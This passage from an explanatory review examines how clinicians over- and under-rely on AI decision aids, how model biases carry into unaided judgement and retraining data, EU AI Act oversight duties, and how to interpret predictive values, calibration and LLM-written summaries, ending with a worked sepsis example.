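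These studies define experience mainly by career stage, which combines age, general practice and skill at the particular task. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), Kücking, Hübner and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to judge whether the skin at the edge of a chronic wound was macerated (softened by moisture). Participants judged six photographs alone and six with an AI recommendation that was wrong half the time, without being told that it could be wrong.

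On average, the nurses and physicians agreed with the wrong recommendations about 39% of the time. Those with a certificate in wound care agreed 29% of the time, compared with 46% for those without one. The difference was still 12.5 percentage points after adjustment for profession, age, sex, diagnostic skill and how useful people found the system. People who found the system more useful agreed with more of its errors. Age made no difference. Physicians agreed 2 points less often than nurses before adjustment and 9 points less often after it.

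The wound-care certificate itself may not have protected clinicians from wrong advice, because those who choose to take such a course may differ in other ways. The measure also counts mistakes that people would have made without the advice, so at least part of the link between skill and resistance arises because skilled clinicians make fewer mistakes on their own. Still, specific knowledge of the task looks more useful than years of service. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study of skin lesions, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from an invented aid, and those who knew some dermatology did better.

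Expertise doesn't fully protect clinicians from wrong advice. Kücking and colleagues cite a heart-tracing study in which wrong automated diagnoses significantly reduced the accuracy of both experts and non-experts. General knowledge of AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice.

### Right advice refused

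Some clinicians barely respond to advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 images, first alone and then with AI support. Their overall accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. Correct advice raised accuracy by 3 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. Early-career dermatologists did not benefit significantly more than those with longer experience.

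Choudhury and colleagues suggest that dermatologists relied less on the aid than the nurses in their own study did because the dermatologists were classifying images in their specialty. The study designs may also explain the difference, since the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study had already committed to an answer when they saw the advice, whereas the nurses had only a recommendation to accept or reject. No study has given both tasks to the same clinicians, so either explanation could be right.

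Clinicians who rely less on advice lose less accuracy when it is wrong, but they also miss more chances to correct their own mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, a 2020 study of melanoma images, dermatologists who had given a wrong answer kept it 54% of the time when the AI gave the right one. Hedman and colleagues' participants kept their wrong diagnosis 746 of the 1,530 times (49%) they received correct advice after making a mistake.

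The eardrum figures suggest that over-reliance and under-reliance can come from the same habit. When participants started out wrong and the AI was right, they moved to the correct diagnosis 51% of the time. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned the correct diagnosis 54% of the time. Disagreement with the AI changed their minds about half the time whether or not it should have. They improved overall because the AI was right on 18 of the 21 photographs, and there is little sign that they could tell which advice to follow. (The three misleading photographs were harder than the others, so the two percentages are not perfectly comparable.)

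Applying the break-even formula to all three experiments shows what low reliance costs.

| | Gain with good advice | Loss with bad advice | Break-even share of bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jabbour and colleagues, no explanation** | 2.9 points | 11.3 points | 20% |
| **Küper and colleagues** | 3 points | 7 points | 30% |
| **Hedman and colleagues** | 16 points | 16 points | 50% |

"Bad advice" means biased predictions in the first row and wrong suggestions in the others. If each aid gave bad advice 14% of the time, as in the eardrum study, the formula gives average gains of about 0.9, 1.6 and 11 points. The group that lost the most to bad advice would also gain the most overall. Its members had more to gain on most photographs because many found eardrums hard to interpret. Even so, a hospital should not judge clinicians' use of an aid only by how often they resist its mistakes, since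 those who lose more to bad advice can still gain more overall.

### From invented tools to patients

These losses don't apply directly to a working hospital, because the researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a hospital should tolerate. It was wrong 14% of the time in the eardrum study, 30% in the main part of the mammogram experiment, and about half the time in the wound, breast-report and nursing studies. The researchers needed many errors to measure the effect with few participants.

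Errors are frequent in these experiments, so participants may notice several and become more careful than they would be at work. The experiments would then understate the loss from each error. Clinicians may also grow more complacent at work, where an aid may have been reliable for years. But participants may assume that the researchers chose a good system and follow it more readily than they would at work, which would make the experiments overstate the loss. Errors should also be rarer in practice, so the average loss would be smaller than in the experiments even if each error did as much damage. An 11-point loss on 2% of patients lowers average accuracy by about 0.2 points.

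The share of patients with the disease is also unrealistic. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer to study how such a high share and AI support affect radiologists. In ordinary screening, radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 women. A reader who expects cancer in half of the images may respond differently to an alert, or its absence, than one who expects it in one of 200.

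A vignette also removes many chances to catch a mistake. A doctor with a real patient can repeat the examination, order another test or ask a colleague, and she will face the consequences if she is wrong. But she may be tired, interrupted and behind schedule. The residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study read descriptions of images rather than the images, so the results may not apply to software that marks a scan.

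Advice may make a clinician more certain without changing her decision, and counting wrong answers can miss this effect. In a 2026 study of ten radiology residents, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, AI changed the rating in 9.7% of readings and the reader's confidence in 19.2%, usually raising it. When only their confidence changed, residents mostly attributed the change to trust in the AI rather than a second look at the image. A clinician who is wrong but more confident may be less likely to order the test that would reveal the error.

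Evidence from actual care is scarce. Strong and colleagues found that most studies of clinicians working with AI measured short-term performance on a task, and few followed patients. The clearest cases of harm come from heart tracings, in the Swedish records and in a study described in *Black Box Warning*. In that study, clinicians accepted about a quarter of wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment. Neither source includes unaided readings for comparison.

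The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden that *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. It compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists in 105,934 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If they had also been overlooking many cancers that the AI failed to flag, more women in the AI group should have developed symptoms before their next screening. The rate of cancers found between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance but shows no sign of harm. The trial tested one system in one country, and a radiologist could still have found some of these cancers if the AI had not rated the image as low risk.

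## How a model's errors carry over into unaided judgement

A hospital can switch off software it finds to be biased, but clinicians who have seen thousands of the model's answers may already have learned to sort cases the way it does, including the ones it gets wrong. Most of the experiments described so far measured decisions made with the advice still on the screen, so they can't show whether clinicians repeat a model's errors once the advice is gone.

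### An invented disease

Vicente and Matute tested the idea with a made-up disease, so that no participant could know anything about it beforehand. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. They learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and they had to pass a short practice test before starting. (For half of them the colours were the other way round.)

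In Experiment 1, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, in which the share of dark cells ranged from 80% to 20%. Half of the students also saw a label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells, which were all labelled positive. None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so students could come to see the aid as reliable before it made an error.

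Students with the aid misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples, compared with 0.69 for students without it. Some of the aided students must have followed the aid far more than others. If they had all been equally likely to make a mistake, the standard deviation of their error counts would have been about 1.3, but it was 3.17.

The results so far show ordinary automation bias. In Experiment 2, 199 online volunteers did the same task, and then all of them classified another 25 samples without an aid. In Experiment 3, 197 volunteers classified 40 samples with the aid and 40 without it, some starting with the aid and others without it. The table shows how often volunteers misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells.

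| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 2: aid, then no aid** | 35% | 18% |
| **Experiment 2: no aid in either phase** | 6% | 5% |
| **Experiment 3: aid, then no aid** | 37% | 33% |
| **Experiment 3: no aid, then aid** | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, taking the aid away halved the error rate but left it more than three times as high as that of people who had never had the aid. In Experiment 3, the error rate hardly fell, even though participants were told on screen that the AI was off. Participants who had already shown that they could do the task alone made as many errors with the aid as those who had it from the start, although Vicente and Matute had expected that working unaided first would protect them.

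The participants' errors show roughly what they had learned. The aid's labels all fit the rule that a sample is positive if more than about 35% of its cells are dark. Someone who followed this rule would misclassify only the samples with 40% dark cells, and participants did classify the other types almost perfectly. Someone following the rule would also call a sample positive if it had equal numbers of dark and light cells. The aid had never labelled such a sample, so Vicente and Matute added five to the unaided phase. In Experiment 3, people who had used the aid called an average of 3.72 of the five positive, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet used it. The difference in Experiment 2 was smaller (2.91 and 2.15).

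Vicente and Matute also consider a less worrying explanation, that people who have relied on an aid need time to start looking carefully again. That could explain the drop in Experiment 2, but if it were right, the errors in Experiment 3 should have faded during the unaided phase, and they didn't.

In Experiment 3, the effect occurred even though 81% of participants said they had noticed some of the aid's mistakes. In later experiments with the same task, warnings about AI errors reduced the effect but did not eliminate it (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*).

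None of these participants was recruited as a clinician, and the task needed no expertise. An experienced radiologist has her own standard for judging scans, and a few dozen wrong labels may not change it. A trainee who uses an aid from her first day is more like the volunteers, who had known the rule for only a few minutes. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their unaided phase immediately followed the aided one, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

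### A nurse who could predict the model

*When the Model Trains You* (Jethro Kwong and colleagues, 2024) describes one clinical case that covers years instead of minutes. The patients were children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that can be a sign of a blocked urinary tract. According to the children's hospital SickKids, in its own account *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, the nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard read kidney ultrasounds almost daily and also oversaw a model that predicted how serious each case was. Over time she found that she could anticipate its predictions. Over three years, the share of children she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58%.

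The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on real patients without letting it inform their care. *The silent trial*, which appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project, reports that the clinical team did not see the predictions. Rickard was unusual in being both a clinician and a member of the research team. Her colleagues call what happened "induced belief revision" and distinguish two forms of it. A clinician can develop an intuition from collecting and labelling the data, or from repeatedly seeing which predictions the model makes for which images.

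The hospital reports the change as a benefit, and it may well have been one. Fewer scans are better if the omitted scans were unnecessary, but the hospital's account gives no figures on missed blockages. It also has no comparison, and a nurse who sees up to 100 of these children a month would probably improve over three years without a model, and might send fewer of them for scans as she grew more confident. Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper cites the case as a change in "a group of clinicians", which overstates the evidence, because the hospital describes only Rickard.

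### When patients' recoveries contradict the label

A doctor might be expected to unlearn a model's mistake once she sees how her patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people who said they worked as doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. (Küper and colleagues' skin study also had 223 participants, but those were dermatologists. The most common specialty here was general medicine.)

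Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, in percentage points.

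| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (70% recover with the drug, 20% without)** | | | |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2 (70% recover with or without the drug)** | | | |
| Patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, the physicians' choices made the AI look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared only these overall rates would conclude that the AI had classified the patients well. To find the mistake, physicians had to compare only the treated patients across the two groups.

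That can't explain Experiment 2, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people judge a treatment largely by how often they see it followed by recovery. On average, a physician saw recovery follow treatment about 16 times in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 times in the other. She also saw only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients go untreated, so she had little to compare the treated ones with. But this lack of data is a small part of the problem. The scale had no negative values, so chance differences would push even a perfect observer's average rating above zero, but only to about 8.

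The AI's label stayed on the screen throughout, so these results are about learning from outcomes, not unaided judgement. They also don't show that the effect depended on the label coming from an AI, and perhaps any official-looking label would have produced it. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification that they did not attribute to an AI. In the new study, physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow it significantly more.

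*Doctors vs. Algorithms* also raises the possibility that the physicians were behaving sensibly, since they knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their choice of whom to treat, but a weaker one of their ratings in Experiment 2, because they could have accepted the AI's label without believing that a useless drug worked.

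### Losing a skill

A clinician who has acquired a model's bias repeats the model's mistakes when working without it. This differs from losing skill from practising less, which leads to more mistakes of every kind, even if the model was excellent. The two problems need different tests, because acquired bias should appear mainly in cases the model gets wrong, whereas loss of skill should appear in all difficult cases.

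The most direct evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor watches. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without this software before and after their clinics began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

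A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the drop. If the patients examined without it in the later period were younger or healthier, they would have had fewer adenomas to find. A heavier workload would also lower detection, as would a change in which examinations the clinics did without software. The review therefore treats the result as a reason for further research, not as an established effect. A stronger study would assign only some clinics to use the software and later test the doctors at all of them without it.

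Even if the software caused the whole drop, it's unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and watched less actively when there was none. People in Wickens and colleagues' simulation similarly did worse just after their aid disappeared. Such a habit might go away after a few days of unassisted work, but a lost skill would take longer to recover. We also can't tell from the overall detection rate whether the doctors were missing the same adenomas that the software tends to miss, which would suggest they had acquired its bias rather than lost a skill.

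The possible loss has to be set against what the software adds when it is on. The review describes two randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Suppose a clinic uses the software for a share *s* of its colonoscopies, gains *g* percentage points on those and loses 6 on the rest. It comes out ahead if *sg* > 6(1 − *s*), or

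*s* > 6/(6 + *g*).

For the gain to outweigh the loss, the clinic has to use the software for more than 29% of its colonoscopies if the gain is 14.4 points, or more than 41% if it is 8.8 points. This is a rough calculation, because the three studies had different patients and different starting rates. A clinic that uses the software for nearly every patient would still gain much more than it lost, and the loss would fall mostly on patients whose doctors had trained or worked with the software and then moved to a clinic without it.

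### From people to a model and back

Clinicians' decisions also go into the records that developers use to build new models, so a clinician who has picked up a bias from one model may pass it on to a later one.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people's judgements to a model trained on them. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people gave this answer 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

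The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, with only 63% correct. When the images are a poor guide to people's answers, a model can reduce its errors by giving the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training models on two artificial sets of answers, each "more sad" 53% of the time. The model trained on otherwise accurate answers reproduced the 3-point bias exactly, while the one trained on random answers classified every image as "more sad".

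A new group of 50 people then worked with the model trained on the human answers. They judged each set of faces themselves, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the model, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were working with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they were not copying it and must have been learning the model's general tendency.

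Three other groups did the same task with a different partner or a false description of the partner. The table shows how often each group changed an answer when the partner disagreed, and how far their first answers moved towards "more sad".

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer | Shift in first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
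| **Model** | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| **People** | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| **People** | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The pathology experiment lacked this comparison. People deferred to the same model about twice as often when they believed it was an AI as when they believed it was a person, and nearly three times as often as they deferred to other people's answers. The participants were not clinicians, and they saw the 12 faces for only half a second, which is too short for anyone to be confident, so the effect on an expert with time to look could be much smaller.

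Exposure to a good model can help in the same way. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage pushed estimates upwards. It influenced participants as much as the accurate one did, but they believed it had affected them less.

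### When influenced decisions become training data

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they stopped before closing it, because they did not train a second model on the answers of people who had worked with the first. A little algebra shows what might happen if they had. Let *h*₀ be people's own bias and *h* the bias in the decisions used for training. Suppose the resulting model has a bias of *kh*, and people who use it move a share *w* of the way from their own bias to the model's. The bias in their decisions is then

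*h*′ = (1 − *w*)*h*₀ + *wkh*.

If *wk* is greater than 1, the bias grows with each new model until it approaches its maximum. In the face experiment, *k* was about 5 and *w* about 0.4, so *wk* was about 2 and the bias would more than double each time. But *k* was 1 when the training answers were accurate apart from the small bias. The loop then preserves the bias people already had, while a bias that began in the model gradually fades as long as people follow the model only partly. Whether medical errors would grow with each model therefore depends a good deal on how noisy the records are.

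The feedback loop could also strengthen an old habit. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of a model that learns to recommend the antibiotic physicians usually prescribed, even if it was not the best choice. If physicians then prescribe it more often because the model recommends it, the next set of records will appear to support it even more.

Researchers have observed most of the separate steps. Obermeyer and colleagues showed how unequal care led to a biased score, and the experiments with wrong advice show that clinicians' decisions move towards a model's while they use it. The evidence that this influence continues after they stop using the model comes mostly from volunteers and one nurse. None of the studies described here trained a new model on clinicians' influenced decisions and measured whether its errors had grown.

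The hydronephrosis model shows how that could happen. Its developers counted a child as having a blockage if the child eventually had surgery for it. Suppose a nurse who has come to judge cases as the model does sends fewer children for scans, and one child she doesn't send has a blockage that a scan would have found. Unless someone discovers it later, the child has no operation, and the next model's training data will label the ultrasound as harmless.

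## What clinicians must learn to read a model's output

A doctor who uses a model trained on that mislabelled ultrasound sees only the model's prediction. To judge it, she needs to know something about how the developers built the model and what its output means for one patient. European law sets out part of what she should be able to do, although much of it does not yet apply to medical devices.

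### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, generally classes a decision aid as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the manufacturer must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits and notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the article's own term), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

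These duties concern the design and supply of the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on manufacturers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, design and context. It also examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. An inspector could check that a manual mentions automation bias, but awareness may not change behaviour much. The Australian medical students knew that their decision aid could be wrong and still acted on most of its false alarms.

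Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, already applies to hospitals as well as manufacturers. It used to require them to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Hospitals must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know and which patients they will use the system on. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

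The Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, until 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A product already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 as written may never apply to medical devices. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a revision of device law, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says aims to speed up access to devices while keeping patient safety the highest priority. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the proposal would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements,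 though the Commission could adopt specific rules for them later.

The European Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements but also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies with an interest in independent testing, warns that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. Hospitals could wait years for the law to settle what their staff should know.

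### Seven questions about a tool

The preamble to the Omnibus mentions two competence frameworks that governments could use to promote AI literacy, one for citizens in general and one for primary and secondary schools. Neither is specific to clinicians.

Abdelqader and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask what decision the tool changes, whether its developers studied similar patients, what the model predicts and how the developers defined the label, and what they compared the model with. Clinicians should also ask, they suggest, how it performs on outcomes that matter, what happens when it is wrong, and who is accountable when it fails. This list is their own proposal, not a professional body's standard, but they say it covers most of the content of formal reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI, for studies of prediction models, and CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials.

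A department can answer most of these questions once, before it buys the tool. A doctor who gets an alert at two in the morning has only seconds, so she needs to know the answers already and focus on whether they apply to her patient.

If a tool "predicts deterioration" but nobody can say what staff should do differently when it does, Abdelqader and colleagues consider it not ready for use. A model's performance also needs to be compared with the alternatives. For example, a new model that ranks a patient with the disease above one without it 85% of the time is only a slight improvement if an existing free score does so 83% of the time. Often the most useful comparison is between clinicians with the model and clinicians without it.

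### What the model predicts and whom it learned from

Developers usually test a model by comparing its answers with experts' labels, and the experts may disagree. Gitau (2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* The diagnosis requires at least 10% of the cells to be abnormal plasma cells of a single origin. In a count of 500 cells, the threshold is 50, so the result can depend on one cell that two experienced specialists would classify differently.

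If one specialist labelled all the training images, the model learns that specialist's habits. If several voted on each cell, the final label usually doesn't show how close the vote was. Gitau points out that a test accuracy of 94% therefore means the model agreed with the labels 94% of the time, not that it is right about patients that often. A clinician should ask how many experts labelled the data and how often they agreed. If they agreed on only 90% of cells, a model that matches one of them on 94% may have learned that expert's quirks.

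Clinicians also need to know where the patients used to train and test a model came from. Developers often test a model on patients from the same source as the training data, which almost always makes it look better than it will be elsewhere. One review cited by Abdelqader and colleagues examined 232 prediction models for COVID-19 and rated almost all of them at high or unclear risk of bias. Another analysis found that most AI devices cleared by the FDA had been tested only in retrospective studies at a single site, with limited information about the patients. A clinician may therefore find that nobody can say whom the model was tested on, which is itself a reason to check the tool's advice more often.

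### What a flag means

An aid's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. When the aid flags a patient, however, the doctor wants to know how likely that patient is to be ill. This probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is.

Suppose an aid has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows the results when two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

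| | Disease in 2% of patients | Disease in 20% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Ill and flagged** | 18 | 180 |
| **Ill and not flagged** | 2 | 20 |
| **Healthy and flagged** | 98 | 80 |
| **Healthy and not flagged** | 882 | 720 |
| **Flagged patients who are ill** | 18 of 116 (15.5%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| **Unflagged patients who are ill** | 2 of 884 (0.2%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

If a doctor in the first clinic took "90% accurate" to mean that nine in ten flagged patients are ill, they would overestimate those patients' risk almost sixfold. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because software that never flagged anybody would be right about 98% of the first clinic's patients, compared with 90% for this aid. Gitau makes the same point about plasma cells. They may be as few as 1% of the cells in a sample, so a model can classify nearly all the cells correctly and still miss the ones that determine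 the diagnosis.

The calculation is quicker with odds. If *p* is the probability of disease before the aid's result, a flag changes the odds as follows:

odds after = *p*/(1 − *p*) × sensitivity/(1 − specificity).

For this aid, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 2% prevalence, the odds go from 1:49 to 9:49, or a probability of 15.5%. The absence of a flag divides the odds by 9.

This version lets a doctor start with her own estimate for the patient instead of the average for the clinic. But she should do so only if her estimate comes from information the aid didn't use. If she suspects an infection because of a fever, and the aid flags the patient because of the same fever, multiplying by 9 counts the fever twice.

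Knowing a model's predictive value also helps to prevent under-reliance. In the first clinic, about five of every six flags are false alarms, and staff could easily learn to ignore them. Yet a flagged patient is almost eight times as likely to be ill as the average patient there (15.5% compared with 2%). Whether to investigate depends on how bad each kind of error is. Investigating every flagged patient finds 18 ill patients and leads to 98 unnecessary investigations, which is worthwhile if missing an ill patient is more than 5.4 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. Investigating everybody would find two more ill patients but add 882 unnecessary investigations, so it would be better only if a miss were more than 441 times as bad.

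Researchers call this kind of comparison decision curve analysis. It tests whether using a model does more good than treating everyone or no one, over a range of thresholds. Abdelqader and colleagues now expect it in any serious study of a prediction model.

### Probabilities and thresholds

Some aids show a probability, which is useful only if the model is well calibrated. Of the patients it gives a 70% risk, for example, about 70% should turn out to have the disease.

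A model can rank patients well and still have poor calibration. Suppose a fault doubles every probability a model produces, so that a patient with a true risk of 10% appears to have a 20% risk. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does any measure based on ranking. But a doctor who compares each number with a treatment threshold will treat too many people. Gitau notes that modern neural networks, the type of model behind most image-reading software, tend to be overconfident, and that a user can't detect this from the output alone. The user needs to see a comparison of predicted and actual rates, preferably from a hospital like their own.

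Many decision aids display a category without its probability. In one of Gitau's examples, a model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a different, immature cell, but the screen shows only "plasma cell". A specialist who knew how close the two probabilities were would look at the cell again, so clinicians should find out whether their software can display them.

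Clinicians should also know the thresholds for a model's risk labels. If "high risk" starts at 10%, the label covers patients at 11% and at 90%, while a patient at 9.9% gets the same reassuring label as one at 1%.

Developers can let a model decline to answer when its confidence is low and refer the case to an expert. Gitau favours this, but it works only if the model's confidence reliably predicts its errors, since an overconfident model will seldom decline the cases it gets wrong. Staff also have to know that a missing answer means the case needs a closer look. If they think it means the software found nothing, they could make an omission error.

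### Groups and unfamiliar patients

An aid can perform well on average but poorly in a small group of patients, so a clinician should look for results from patients like hers and the number of cases behind them. If an aid detected a disease in 9 of the 10 patients in a group who had it, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. If it detected the disease in 90 of 100 such patients, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%.

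Abdelqader and colleagues want a model's results broken down by age, sex, race and ethnicity, language, insurance, disability, other illnesses and hospital site. The form of the disease can matter as much. Gitau warns that a model could do well on typical plasma cells and fail on plasmablastic ones. Plasmablastic cells are most common in high-grade disease, where correct classification matters most for treatment.

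A patient may also be unlike anyone in the training data. The best place to start checking is the manufacturer's instructions for use. Under the AI Act's definitions, these describe the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the instructions cover only adults on hospital wards, they don't cover a child in a clinic.

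Other signs are in the patient's record. An input may be missing or hours old. A treatment may have changed what an input means, as when a model uses pulse rate to detect deterioration and the patient takes a drug that slows the heart. The hospital may also have changed, such as by buying new laboratory equipment or recording diagnoses differently. Abdelqader and colleagues note that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic behaved unpredictably during it. In all these cases the software may produce an ordinary-looking result, so the clinician has to notice the problem from what she knows about the patient.

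### Checking what a language model writes

An LLM's summary of a patient's record usually comes with no sensitivity, specificity or probability. It can contain invented facts, leave out important ones, and sound equally confident throughout.

A clinician can catch an invented fact by checking each statement in the summary against the record. This won't reveal an omission, because nothing in the summary points to what is missing. To find omissions, she has to start from the record with a short list of things the summary must include, such as allergies, current drugs and recent test results. The summary's tone doesn't help with either error, since even a statement that the model is certain is generated text rather than a tested probability.

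Even when each statement in a summary is very likely to be correct, the summary as a whole can have a substantial chance of containing a mistake. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements, each with a 98% chance of being correct, and errors occur independently. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one summary in three would contain at least one mistake.

Abdelqader and colleagues propose matching oversight to risk. In their scheme, ordinary professional review is enough for drafts of patient leaflets and for chart summaries that a clinician will check. Diagnostic suggestions and medication summaries need stronger safeguards, including local testing and mandatory review. Hospitals should avoid autonomous diagnosis, autonomous prescribing and unsupervised triage unless they have formal evidence and governance for them. The categories overlap because most chart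 summaries include a list of medications. It would be sensible to check that list as carefully as a separate medication summary.

Notes drafted by software that listens to the consultation are harder to check. The clinician may have only her memory to compare the draft with, so she should read it soon after the patient leaves. Abdelqader and colleagues also mention the open question of whether speech recognition works less well for some races and dialects. If it does, those patients' notes will need more correction.

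A clinician must also be able to recognise when an LLM is right. In a randomised trial that Abdelqader and colleagues describe, physicians with access to an LLM diagnosed no better than those using conventional resources, although the LLM alone outperformed both groups. Those with access may have rejected correct suggestions or asked the wrong questions. AI assistance can still help, since clinicians did better with AMIE, a research system for diagnosis, than with ordinary search tools or no help.

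### One patient from start to finish

Suppose a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department four days after a caesarean section. She has pain in her lower abdomen and has been shivering. The doctor is worried about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before looking at the hospital's sepsis aid, the doctor writes down her own estimate of the chance of sepsis, 20%.

The aid shows "low risk". According to its instructions, it predicts sepsis within the next 12 hours, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The developers used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. They trained the model on adults on general wards and excluded women who had recently given birth.

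The doctor therefore knows that nobody has tested the aid on patients like this one. She also looks at the inputs. The patient's temperature was normal on arrival, but the aid doesn't account for the paracetamol she had taken two hours earlier, which can bring down a fever. Her last recorded pulse is three hours old. The billing codes are another weakness because they leave out undiagnosed cases of sepsis, but the doctor can learn little from that about this patient.

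If she ignored these problems and took the aid's stated accuracy at face value, she would convert her estimate of 20% to odds of 1:4 and divide by 9, which gives 1:36, or a risk of 2.7%. If the hospital's threshold for blood tests is a 1% risk of sepsis, she should order them even if she fully trusts the aid.

To check the advice, she needs evidence that the aid did not use, so reading the same temperature again would add nothing. She measures the pulse herself, examines the patient, and orders blood cultures and a lactate test, because lactate often rises in severe sepsis. The pulse is 122, the womb is very tender, and lactate is almost twice the upper limit of normal. She rejects the aid's advice, starts antibiotics and calls the obstetric team. If all these findings had been normal, she would have had good reason to shift her own assessment towards the aid's and keep the patient under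 observation.

The clinician's note should record her original estimate, the aid's output with the time and software version, her reasons for rejecting that output, and the new findings. Somebody should add the final diagnosis later. A diagnosis of sepsis doesn't prove that the aid is faulty, because an aid with 90% sensitivity misses one septic patient in ten even when it works as specified.

The same method can also lead her to follow advice she doubts. If she put another patient's risk at 2% and the aid flagged him, his risk would rise to 15.5%. The flag would probably be a false alarm, but she should still order the tests.

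### What needs an audit

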